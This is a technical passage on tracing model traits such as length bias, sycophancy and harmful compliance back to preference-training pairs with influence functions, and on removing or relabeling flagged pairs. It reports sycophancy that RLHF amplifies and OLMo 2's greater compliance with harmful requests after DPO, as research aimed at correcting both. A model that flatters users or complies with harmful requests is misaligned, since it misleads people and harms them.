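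By the annotators' judgment, swapping all of the top 100 length labels would fix 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong. Min and colleagues reversed the highest-scoring labels in the planted datasets and retrained, which raised accuracy on the test sets they had used to compute the scores.

### Steering a simulated labeler

Scores that are unreliable for single pairs can still reveal how a labeler tends to judge. To show this, Min and colleagues simulated two labelers using HelpSteer2, in which people rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeler weights the four ratings and prefers the response with the higher total.

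The expert, Alice, uses the weights 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she penalizes verbosity. All five versions of Bob, the non-expert, reward it. One version uses the weights 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If two responses differ only in that one is a point more correct and the other a point more verbose, Alice prefers the more correct response and this version of Bob prefers the more verbose one.

1. Bob labels 8,218 training pairs, and Alice labels 432 test pairs. The two agree on about 73% of the training pairs.
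2. The researchers train a reward model on Bob's labels and compute each pair's influence on the loss for Alice's labels.
3. They split Bob's pairs at the median score and treat the half that raises Alice's loss most as suspect.
4. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's four ratings from the chosen response's. A linear classifier then learns to tell the suspect half from the other half using these differences.
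5. The classifier's weights become Bob's new weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45. The reward model's accuracy improved by only 2.2%. When the researchers used nearest neighbors or Mahalanobis distance instead of influence, Bob became worse on every measure.

Step 3 marks half of the pairs as suspect, but Bob and Alice disagree on only about 27%, so many of those marks must be wrong. The method still works because the classifier depends only on the average difference between the halves, and individual errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. Someone tracing a trait could likewise fit influence scores to measured attributes such as length, hedging or praise to learn what the high-scoring pairs have in common.

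The labelers, Alice and Bob, were simulated. The simulation assumes that they would give every response the same four ratings and differ only in how they weigh them, and that Bob can adopt new weights exactly. Min and colleagues acknowledge that people would more likely learn from a few high- and low-scoring examples.

### Toxicity, bias, truthfulness and privacy

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) applied influence estimates to a wider range of traits, without planted labels. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They started with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then used either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes a reward model's scores.

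Averaged over the models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. The models got better at recognizing immoral actions, and toxicity hardly changed. The stereotype test measures whether the model agrees with a biased statement, and Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the increase in agreement. Most of that increase came from supervised fine-tuning, so the comparisons were probably not the main cause.

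To find the data responsible, they computed DataInf scores separately for each stage, using that stage's loss. For PPO, they used the reward model's loss, so those scores describe the reward model and not the assistant. The target compared a model's answers from before and after the stage. They then summarized each stage with a contribution score,

$$\bar{I} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{I'_i}{\max_j |I'_j|}$$

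where $I'_i$ is the estimated effect of pair $i$ on the test loss. A positive value means that the average pair pushed the model in the direction in which it actually changed.

Some of these values match the measured changes. Privacy leaks rose mostly after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia-6.9B, the privacy score was 0.040 for fine-tuning and 0.124 for DPO. For stereotypes in Llama-7B, the score was higher for fine-tuning (0.115) than for DPO (0.027). Li and colleagues take this agreement as a cross-check of their method.

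However, the cross-check is weak. Influence scores sum to zero at a converged minimum, so a nonzero average mainly reflects how far the model is from such a minimum. The researchers also compressed each fully trained model's weight changes into a small low-rank adapter before computing the scores, which would move the model further from the minimum. Dividing by the largest score also lets a single extreme pair shrink the average for the whole dataset.

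To test the scores of individual pairs, Li and colleagues picked examples that looked harmful to them and checked the scores. In one, the user asked whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen response began by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded. The scores mostly matched the researchers' intuition, but the researchers checked only a few hand-picked examples, so it is unclear how often the ranking is right. They suggest removing high-scoring pairs but did not retrain to test this.

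### What planted flips leave out

In the planted length data, each altered label contradicts a crowdworker who preferred the shorter response, so the label is biased and probably wrong. Natural length bias is harder to separate from quality because the longer response is often better.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) encountered this problem with a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. Their method, which is closely related to influence functions, samples many slightly altered versions of the trained model and measures how each training pair's loss varies together with the loss on test questions. Each test question had correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. The researchers used the measurements to reweight the training pairs so that the model would rely less on style.

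The average weight was 0.97, but it was only 0.27 for the 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. About a quarter of these pairs received a negative weight, which meant swapping their labels. Length accounted for much of the reduction, since other pairs with a similar length imbalance averaged 0.56.

The model evidently learned something useful from many of these pairs. After retraining on the new weights, its accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, fell from 96% to 52% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. When Wang and colleagues reset the 2,112 weights to 1, accuracy recovered to 83%. In a planted test, pairs like these would add to the false positives, but the AUC would not measure how much editing them harms the model.

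Natural bias also comes without a record of which labels it caused, and sometimes no such record could exist. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a bias that shifts the probability of preferring one kind of response from 0.50 to 0.53, which raises its fitted reward advantage by about 0.12. Among 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, about 530 labels would then favor that kind of response instead of 500. Nothing distinguishes the 30 extra labels from the other 500, so no detector could pick them out. Researchers can only study how much each pair contributes to the trait and what happens when they remove or reweight a group of pairs.

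For sycophancy, planted flips also assume that the harm comes from pairs in which one response is visibly more sycophantic. A theoretical argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) partly supports this. If a reward model could score each response independently, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one could directly favor agreement. But real models share parameters across responses, so other comparisons can also increase sycophancy. OLMo 3's Qwen pairs did so with almost no comparisons between agreeing and correcting responses, and a test built on visible differences can't show whether a method would find pairs like those.

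Results on natural errors have been weaker so far. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used influence scores to remove the worst 10% of human-labeled summary comparisons. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

A planted test could be more realistic if it altered only labels on which annotators were nearly split, with a higher probability when the responses differed more in length. The altered labels would then be less obviously wrong, and some would match a reasonable judge's choice. Even the simple version is a useful check before scoring real data, because an AUC well below 0.5 usually means someone has reversed a sign or chosen the wrong test pairs.

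## Checking whether the scores predict retraining

A planted test can show that a method finds altered labels, but not that those labels changed the model. Checking a ranking of real data requires editing the data, retraining from the same SFT checkpoint, and comparing the change in the trait with the change the scores predicted. Retraining takes far more compute than computing the scores, so it helps to know in advance how many runs a test needs.

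### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a widely used test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a trait $T$ and influence scores $I_i$, it works like this:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training pairs, all of the same size, such as half the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its trait, $T(S_j)$.
3. Predict the trait for each subset by adding up the scores of its pairs: $g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} I_i$.
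4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measurements. This correlation compares only ranks. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose there are six pairs, A to F, with scores of 5, 3, 1, 0, −2 and −4. Five subsets of three pairs might give these results:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Trait after retraining | Actual rank |
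|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A, C, E | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, D, E | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B, C, F | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| C, E, F | −5 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is $1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$.

Because only the order counts, scores that are all ten times too large get the same LDS as correct ones. The LDS is also weak evidence of how well the scores predict the effect of deleting a whole cluster of similar pairs, because a random half of the data will nearly always contain about half of any large cluster. The LDS of a trivial predictor is a useful baseline. For length bias, this predictor could be the sum of the differences in word count between chosen and rejected responses, and if it predicts retraining equally well, there was no need to compute gradients.

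Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 models are needed, but they average the LDS over many test examples. Someone tracing a trait usually has a single target, such as the average margin on matched pairs. With one target and 100 subsets, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so if the measured LDS is 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Why one pair disappears in the noise

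Two runs on identical data produce different models if the data order or the adapter's random starting values differ. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution and ask how leaving out an example changes that distribution. They call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution so little that detecting the shift takes a great many runs. They also found examples whose removal changes the spread of outcomes considerably but barely changes the average, an effect that comparing averages would miss.

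Suppose that DPO on 10,000 pairs raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 20 percentage points, and that the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation $s$ of one point. If every pair contributed equally, each would account for 0.002 points. The difference between two averages of $k$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, that standard error must be no more than about $\delta/2.8$, which gives

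$$k \approx 16\,(s/\delta)^2$$

For a single pair, this comes to four million runs on each version of the data. If removing 1,000 pairs lowers the rate by two points, the formula gives four runs per version, and the correction for small samples raises that number to six. An effect of one point requires about 17 runs per version, and an effect of half a point requires about 64.

Some of the variation comes from the test rather than the training. With 500 test answers, sampling alone gives a rate near 30% a standard error of about two percentage points. Using more prompts, or measuring a margin on fixed test pairs, reduces this error.

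Seed noise also limits the LDS. If differences between seeds account for half the variance in the measured traits, even a perfect method would reach an LDS of only about 0.7. The limit could be lower, because thousands of small effects mostly cancel and random halves of a preference dataset may therefore differ very little in the trait. Training a few subsets with several seeds each will show whether an LDS is worth computing.

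One way to avoid the noise is to replay a training run exactly, with the same starting point and batches, but leave one example out of its update. Liu and colleagues did this with dropout off and higher numerical precision so that they could detect tiny changes in the loss. This method can test single examples, but the result applies only to that run. A developer who retrains on edited data will get different batches, so they need to know what happens across seeds.

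### Removing the top of the ranking

A group test usually takes less compute than an LDS and is closer to what a developer plans to do. It compares the trait in models trained on all the data, on the data without the top-ranked pairs, and on the data without the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

The random removal matters because removing any 10% of the pairs also cuts training steps by 10%, which may slightly weaken any trait that DPO strengthens. Each control run should draw a new random set. A stricter control removes pairs with the same lengths and sources as those selected by their scores. If this weakens the trait just as much, the scores only identify long responses or one unusual source.

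Removing the pairs at the bottom of the ranking should strengthen the trait, as it did when Paulo and colleagues removed the least influential career advice. The test needs six runs for each of these versions of the data, or about 30 in total, which is manageable with low-rank adapters.

A ranking can look reasonable and still predict retraining poorly. Matlin and colleagues report that Coalson and colleagues first tried deleting whole documents in a pretraining experiment on toxicity. Dropping the top 10% by EK-FAC influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, got 21% worse. Documents had scored high for toxic passages, but also for common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. A preference pair could likewise score high because of a few tokens unrelated to the trait.

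We can compare the rankings from two methods, or from two seeds of one method, without editing any data. Two unrelated top-10% lists share about 10% of their pairs, so an overlap near that level means at least one list is useless. A large overlap is only weak evidence that the rankings are right, because methods that use the same gradients can share the same errors.

### The argument over fragility

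The dispute over whether influence scores predict retraining goes back to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). The paper first tested a tiny network trained on the Iris flower dataset, for which the exact Hessian could be computed. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when it was not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the retraining results themselves were too noisy to be a reliable reference. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating the estimates.

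Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions describe a small adjustment to the finished model rather than the result of retraining. They named this adjustment the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For most of the networks they tested, the error in estimating the PBRF was at most a tenth of the gap between the PBRF and retraining. They also argued that retraining can be the worse guide, because if a model hasn't converged, continuing to train it without an example mostly shows the effect of training for longer.

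Influence functions seemed to do worse on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then traced harmful answers back to the training data. On Llama, DataInf ranked a harmful example first 7.3% of the time, and two other gradient methods did so less than 1% of the time. Comparing activations did so 97.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attributed the poor results to errors in the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence, and added that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behavior. Their test favors methods that measure similarity, though, because it counts a method as right when it finds examples similar to the test answer.

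### Evidence since 2025

More recently, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether influence functions work in general. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods and simpler baselines on selecting training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts, and found that none was best on all three.

Their results for data selection show why random controls need repeating. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three random selections, and the models scored 60.9, 59.4 and 60.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Selecting data with LESS gave a score of 60.0, which is indistinguishable from random selection, and selecting it with gradient cosine similarity gave 58.4. If they had compared LESS with only the second random selection, it would have looked slightly helpful.

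In the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of harmful requests to the training data. With Llama-3.2-1B, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.695 to 0.481 for LESS and from 0.609 to 0.334 for EK-FAC. The score for WildGuard, a safety classifier, hardly changed (0.827 to 0.817). LESS and EK-FAC, which are gradient methods, had confused harmful answers with safe answers to similar prompts. When tracing sycophancy, the equivalent mistake would be to flag pairs whose chosen response politely corrects the user.

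The gradient methods did better at tracing facts once the researchers replaced names in the data so that matching words was no longer enough to find the right examples. Retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic made the model safer.

Summed influence scores failed more seriously when Heo and colleagues used them to choose data. They selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the results over five seeds and seven tasks. Random selection scored 63.0, LESS 61.2 and ordinary influence 57.3. On grade-school math, ordinary influence scored 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selection. The highest-scoring examples tend to be alike, and near-copies add little. Adding the term for interactions between examples raised the average to 66.9.

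Deleting top-scoring pairs needn't do equally badly, since summed scores tend to understate the effect of deleting a redundant group.

The best correlations with retraining come from methods that follow the training run step by step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traced most of the avoidable error in earlier versions to a mismatch of optimizers, since the formulas assumed plain gradient descent while the models had trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and replayed the run with single examples left out:

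| Learning rate | Correlation, assuming plain gradient descent | Correlation, accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The learning rate matters because each step adds an error that grows with its size. DPO without adapters often uses rates near the bottom of this table, which is encouraging, but training with adapters usually requires much higher rates.

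With the same AdamW method, Liu and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.845 on GPT-2, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833. That run used only 512 short sequences in batches of 32, or 16 updates. Errors accumulate over the updates, so the effects of retraining are much harder to predict for a DPO run of 2,000 updates.

Theory gives some support to using scores for ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) concludes that TRAK's linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a remedy. Some new work also evaluates against the PBRF instead of against retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, tests group influence this way, so a developer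 couldn't use a good result there to predict what retraining will do.

None of these studies reports a retraining correlation for DPO. Goodfire retrained OLMo 2 with DPO on edited data, but it compared the results of different edits with each other, not predicted effects with actual ones. For now, anyone who uses influence scores on DPO data has to measure how accurate the scores are on their own model.

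### Pruning a reward model's data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran the one direct test of pruning by influence for reward models. They used Llama-3.2-1B with low-rank adapters and a public dataset of human choices between summaries. To save compute, they kept about 8,500 pairs in which at least one summary was short and left out the original posts, so the reward model had to score each summary without the post it summarized.

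They scored each pair by its average influence on the loss over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful ones and retrained from the original checkpoint. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random or by gradient similarity. Removing the worst 10% by influence raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on all the data, and it beat removing 10% by either of the other methods. With 15% removed, accuracy was about the same as with all the data.

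The gain is not statistically significant because, with 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is as large as the gain. Detecting such a gain reliably would take roughly 17,000 test pairs for each model, or fewer if both models answer the same ones. The error bars also account only for the choice of test pairs, not for the training seed, which could easily change accuracy by a similar amount.

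Influence and gradient similarity agreed strongly on which pairs were worst, but their agreement on the best pairs was close to chance. If both methods ranked mostly the same pairs worst, removing those pairs should have had similar effects. But the pruning results differed, and gradient similarity did no better than random removal. The most likely explanation is that some of the differences between methods were noise.

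Gradient similarity did better at the other end of the ranking. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, whereas removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the loss is nearly flat around helpful pairs and that the inverse Hessian therefore makes little difference there. But if so, the two methods should have agreed on the best pairs. Their solver may be part of the problem, because conjugate gradient assumes a fixed matrix and they re-estimated the curvature from 20 random pairs at every step.

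The study measured general accuracy, and the same end of the ranking may not be reliable for tracing a trait. Pairs that hurt accuracy tend to contradict the rest of the data. But if most of the labels favor longer answers, the pairs behind the length bias agree with the rest, so they may be more like the pairs on which the two methods disagreed.

### Distortions to look for

In DPO, the most obvious distortion in the scores comes from response length. Liu and colleagues write an example's gradient in each layer as a sum with one term per token. A 400-token response has a gradient about twice as large as a 100-token one if the terms point in unrelated directions, and four times as large if they all point the same way. Long pairs then cluster at both ends of the ranking, including the end where pairs supposedly weaken the trait. Plotting the absolute score against the total number of tokens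 will show this.

Dividing by the size of the gradient, as the cosine does, is a partial remedy. In DATE-LM's toxicity task with Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.550 to 0.686, although Jiao and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of length. The distortion is a particular problem for a trait such as length bias, because a working method would also produce a list full of long responses.

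The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the method, because a pair's weight in the formula shrinks as the model learns the pair. If the top few hundred pairs change completely between neighboring checkpoints, the scores reflect when they were computed. Methods that follow the whole training run have a related problem. On small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that their scores ranked examples within a batch more accurately when the batch came late in training. Retraining with the data in a different order shows whether a pair's rank depends on when the model saw it.

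A quick way to check whether the ranking depends on damping is to recompute the scores with $\lambda$ ten times larger and ten times smaller. Too much damping makes the ranking converge on plain gradient similarity. With too little, a few pairs may get enormous scores because the inverse Hessian magnifies errors in nearly flat directions. Heo and colleagues found that their comparisons held up across damping values, but their models were small. In the case where Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.508, the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping.

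Compressing the gradients adds another source of error. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, TRAK can fail to identify influential examples at all if it uses too few random projections. When that happens, compressing the gradients again with a new random seed produces a noticeably different list of influential examples, even with the same model and data.

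## Removing a flagged comparison or reversing its label

Once a ranking has passed these checks, a developer must decide what to do with the pairs at the top. The simplest option is to remove them. The developer can also swap the chosen and rejected responses, give the pairs less weight, ask a person to judge them again, or drop every pair from the same source. The choice matters because swapping a pair can change the model many times as much as removing it.

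### A scale from trust to reversal

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, put most of these options on one scale. They give each pair a reliability $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the recorded label matches the true preference. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of $p$, the pair's loss becomes

$$-\log\big[\rho\,p + (1-\rho)(1-p)\big]$$

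This is the ordinary DPO loss at $\rho = 1$ and the DPO loss with the labels swapped at $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the bracket equals one half whatever the model predicts, so the pair contributes no gradient and training proceeds as if the pair were absent.

Values of $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1 weaken a pair's effect, and they weaken surprising pairs most. With $\rho = 0.75$, a pair's upward push on its own margin falls from 0.80 to 0.23 if $p = 0.2$, but only from 0.050 to 0.033 if $p = 0.95$. The more common way to down-weight a pair, multiplying its loss by a constant, would reduce both by the same proportion.

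Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each pair as a mixture of three cases: correctly labeled, flipped or tied. They argue that discarding suspicious pairs wastes information that a corrected label would preserve. The first two cases use the ordinary loss and the swapped loss. The loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \log\big(1 + e^{|m|}\big)$$

which always equals the larger of the other two. If the margin $m$ is positive, the tie loss pushes it down as hard as a swap would, but it stops at zero. That could suit a pair whose responses are equally good and differ mainly in length. Removing the pair leaves its margin wherever the other pairs put it, whereas the tie loss trains the model to score the two responses equally.

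Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. But with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ROPO, which filters out noisy pairs, did slightly better than PLC-DPO on one benchmark (58.7% to 58.1%). With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO lost to ordinary DPO on two of seven benchmarks.

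Both methods set the weights from the model's own margins, so like other margin-based methods they can reinforce a bias that most labels share. Tracing a trait would require weights from influence scores or human review instead. Another option is to learn the weights. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does this by adjusting each pair's weight according to a separate objective, which could in principle be a trait target.

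### Why swapping has the larger effect

The influence score of a pair is $(1-p_i)A_i$, where $A_i = \nabla T^\top H^{-1}\nabla m_i$ measures how much the trait would rise if training pushed the pair's margin up. We can compute the effect of reversing the pair's label from the same quantities.

1. Removing the pair takes its loss, $\ell(m_i)$, out of the average. The trait changes by about $-(1-p_i)A_i/n$.
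2. Swapping the pair also adds the loss for the opposite label, $\ell(-m_i)$. The gradient of that loss is $p_i\nabla m_i$, so adding it changes the trait by a further $-p_iA_i/n$.
3. The two changes add up to $-A_i/n$, and $p_i$ drops out.

A swap therefore has $1/(1-p_i)$ times the effect of a removal. The ratio is 1.25 at $p_i = 0.2$, 2 at $p_i = 0.5$ (the value for every pair at the start of DPO) and 20 at $p_i = 0.95$. A pair that the model fits well has almost no weight in the gradient, so removing it changes little, but its swapped version has nearly the maximum weight.

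The ten length pairs, where $w$ is the length coefficient and starts at 0.847, show how good the approximation is:

| Edit | Longer chosen / shorter chosen | Refitted $w$ | Actual change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one longer-chosen pair | 6 / 3 | 0.693 | −0.154 | −0.143 |
| Swap one longer-chosen pair | 6 / 4 | 0.405 | −0.442 | −0.476 |
| Swap two longer-chosen pairs | 5 / 5 | 0 | −0.847 | −0.952 |
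| Swap three longer-chosen pairs | 4 / 6 | −0.405 | −1.253 | −1.429 |
| Remove one shorter-chosen pair | 7 / 2 | 1.253 | +0.405 | +0.333 |
| Swap one shorter-chosen pair | 8 / 2 | 1.386 | +0.539 | +0.476 |

The pairs in which the longer answer was chosen have $p = 0.7$, so the predicted ratio is 3.3, and the actual ratio is 2.9. Reversing the labels of two pairs eliminates the length bias, while doing so by removal takes four pairs. Reversing a third label creates a bias toward short answers.

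The ratio of 20 holds only when many other pairs support the same margin. If the longer response won in 95 of 100 pairs, removing one of the 95 lowers $w$ by 0.011 and swapping it lowers $w$ by 0.193, 18 times as much. But if a single pair is the only evidence for a parameter that training has brought to 2.94, removing the pair returns the parameter to zero and swapping the pair takes it to −2.94, exactly twice the change.

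Blank and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen pairs shows the same overshoot in a real model. Removing all the pairs would have left sycophancy at the SFT checkpoint's 12%, but reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

### What a wrong flag costs

Reversing a label has a larger effect than removing the comparison, but that helps only if the flag is right. Suppose a detector flags a correct label to which the model gives a probability of 0.95. Removing the comparison does almost no harm, since the model would have learned the same preference from the others. Reversing the label teaches the opposite preference, with about 20 times the effect of removal.

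We can work out how accurate the flags have to be. Let $q$ be the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and let $p_w$ and $p_r$ be the average probabilities that the model gives to the wrong and the right ones. If the pairs are otherwise equally influential, swapping all of them moves the model toward the correct preferences by an amount proportional to $q - (1-q)$. Removing them moves it by $q(1-p_w) - (1-q)(1-p_r)$. Swapping is the better edit when

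$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{p_r}{p_w}$$

With $p_w = 0.3$ and $p_r = 0.8$, at least 73% of the flagged labels must be wrong for reversing them to give a larger benefit than removing them. Real rankings may not be that accurate. Of the 100 HH-RLHF labels that Min and colleagues flagged for length, annotators judged 47 wrong and 38 right. At the same assumed probabilities, reversing all 100 labels gives a net benefit of 9 units, and removing the comparisons gives 25.

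A pair can strengthen length bias even if its longer response deserved to win. Reversing its label would reduce the bias more than removing the pair would. A developer who measured only the bias would see a better result and might not notice that the model had learned to prefer some worse answers.

For some pairs, even a perfect model can't settle whether the label is wrong. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal judge who knows the true margin $d$, has one recorded label, and assumes a 50% chance of a flip. This judge will still misclassify the label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Identifying every flip among 10,000 pairs would take margins above about 9. Pairs with small margins should therefore go back to people, because a fresh judgment adds information that a better model can't.

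### The OLMo 2 experiment

Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 7B provides the most direct comparison of these edits on unaltered data. The model had become more willing to comply with some harmful requests after DPO. The researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs with their difference-vector probe, edited the top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

For these pairs, several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o, rather than a person, graded the answers. The best-graded answer became the chosen response, and the rejected response was picked at random from the rest. A grader that gives credit for following instructions would tend to give refusals lower grades, which may explain why, in many of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

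To measure the behavior, Goodfire used 120 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, with GPT-5-mini grading the answers. The ranking had used a different set of prompts. The largest edits gave these results:

| Edit | Pairs affected | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
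| Swap the same pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 78% | The same, plus a small loss in mathematics |
| Drop four of the 20 source models | Every pair with a response from any of them | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Reversing the labels of the flagged comparisons left 22% of the behavior, and removing the comparisons left 37%. The derivation suggests a wider gap, with reversal having at least twice the effect of removal for pairs that the model has learned to fit. But removal already reduced the behavior by 63%, and no reduction can exceed 100%, so a test at this dose can't show the full difference between the two edits.

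The loss in mathematics grew with the number of swapped pairs. Removing the same pairs caused no noticeable loss, so the reversed labels must have been responsible. The 30,000 pairs probably included many ordinary ones whose chosen response was better, and swapping those trained the model to prefer the worse answer.

Goodfire also compared the probe with two other rankings, one from a language-model judge that rated toxicity and one from a version of LESS adapted to DPO. With the smallest edit, both reduced the behavior more than the probe did. With the largest edit, the probe reduced it most, whether pairs were removed or swapped. The judge may have done worse there because its score separates only the openly toxic pairs. Most pairs in a preference dataset contain nothing toxic in either response, so the judge has little basis for ranking them.

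Ranking the whole dataset cost about $320 in computing with LESS, $30 with the probe and $500 with the judge. LESS and the probe also needed the costly search for prompts that trigger the behavior, so the judge may well be the cheapest of the three for a single trait that is hard to trigger.

The result for LESS is weak evidence about gradient methods in general. Goodfire computed the gradients on an adapter trained for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, about 19,000 pairs, and LESS doesn't use the inverse Hessian. A method that followed the actual DPO run might have ranked the pairs better.

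### Dropping a whole source

The 84% reduction did not require accurate scores for individual pairs. For each of the 20 source models, Goodfire calculated what share of its chosen responses appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. It then dropped every pair that included a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. Errors in single scores largely average out when a model has thousands of responses.

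However, this edit is much larger than the others. If all 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four would remove about 37% of the data, or 139,000 pairs. The 84% is also the best of several results. Goodfire tried four rankings (the probe, two versions of the judge, and a variant of the probe that uses the closest match to any single example), and each gave a different set of four models to drop. The variant's set worked best. Because the 84% was measured on the same 120 prompts that showed which set was best, it is probably a little optimistic. A fair control would drop four models at random.

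Dropping a source makes sense when the problem is how its responses compare with those from other sources, as with OLMo 3's Qwen pairs. But it also removes everything useful the model learned from that source, and testing only mathematics would not reveal that loss. Ai2 reports that Goodfire has since tested more targeted edits on OLMo 3's preference data.

### Relabeling in a reward model

Min and colleagues tested relabeling on reward models. They planted 984 length-biased labels in HH-RLHF data, then swapped the labels on the pairs with the highest influence scores and retrained. The number of labels they swapped ranged from half to one and a half times the number they had planted.

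| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter response won | Accuracy where the longer response won | Accuracy on all held-out pairs | How often the model prefers the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47% | 53% |
| 492 pairs swapped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 48% | 56% |
| 984 pairs swapped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 49% | 59% |
| 1,476 pairs swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49% | 63% |
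| Original labels, nothing planted | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49% | 58% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two and the number of held-out pairs of each kind (2,629 and 3,492). Swapping clearly changed the model's preference for length, and each larger edit changed it more. It is less clear whether the model improved, since overall accuracy rose by only about two points and stayed below 50%. Crowdworkers had preferred the shorter response in 43% of the held-out pairs. The model already preferred it more often than that before any swap, and after the largest edit it preferred the shorter response in 63% of pairs.

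After the largest edit, the model was more accurate on the shorter-chosen pairs than one trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the swaps also corrected biased labels already in HH-RLHF, which is possible because their human review found many such labels. But the model was also less accurate on the other pairs, and a stronger preference for short answers would also explain both results.

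The results for sycophancy are more encouraging. Swapping 939 labels, again one and a half times the number planted, raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs whose chosen response was the less sycophantic one, but lowered it from 74% to 68% on the opposite pairs. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels. The test sets are small, though, with 171 and 150 pairs.

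The main weakness is that Min and colleagues ranked the training pairs by their effect on the loss over one set of test pairs, then reported accuracy on the same set, so some improvement there was almost guaranteed. The risk of fitting the edit to particular test pairs is greatest where there are only 171 of them. They did not use the opposite sets in the ranking, and accuracy fell on both.

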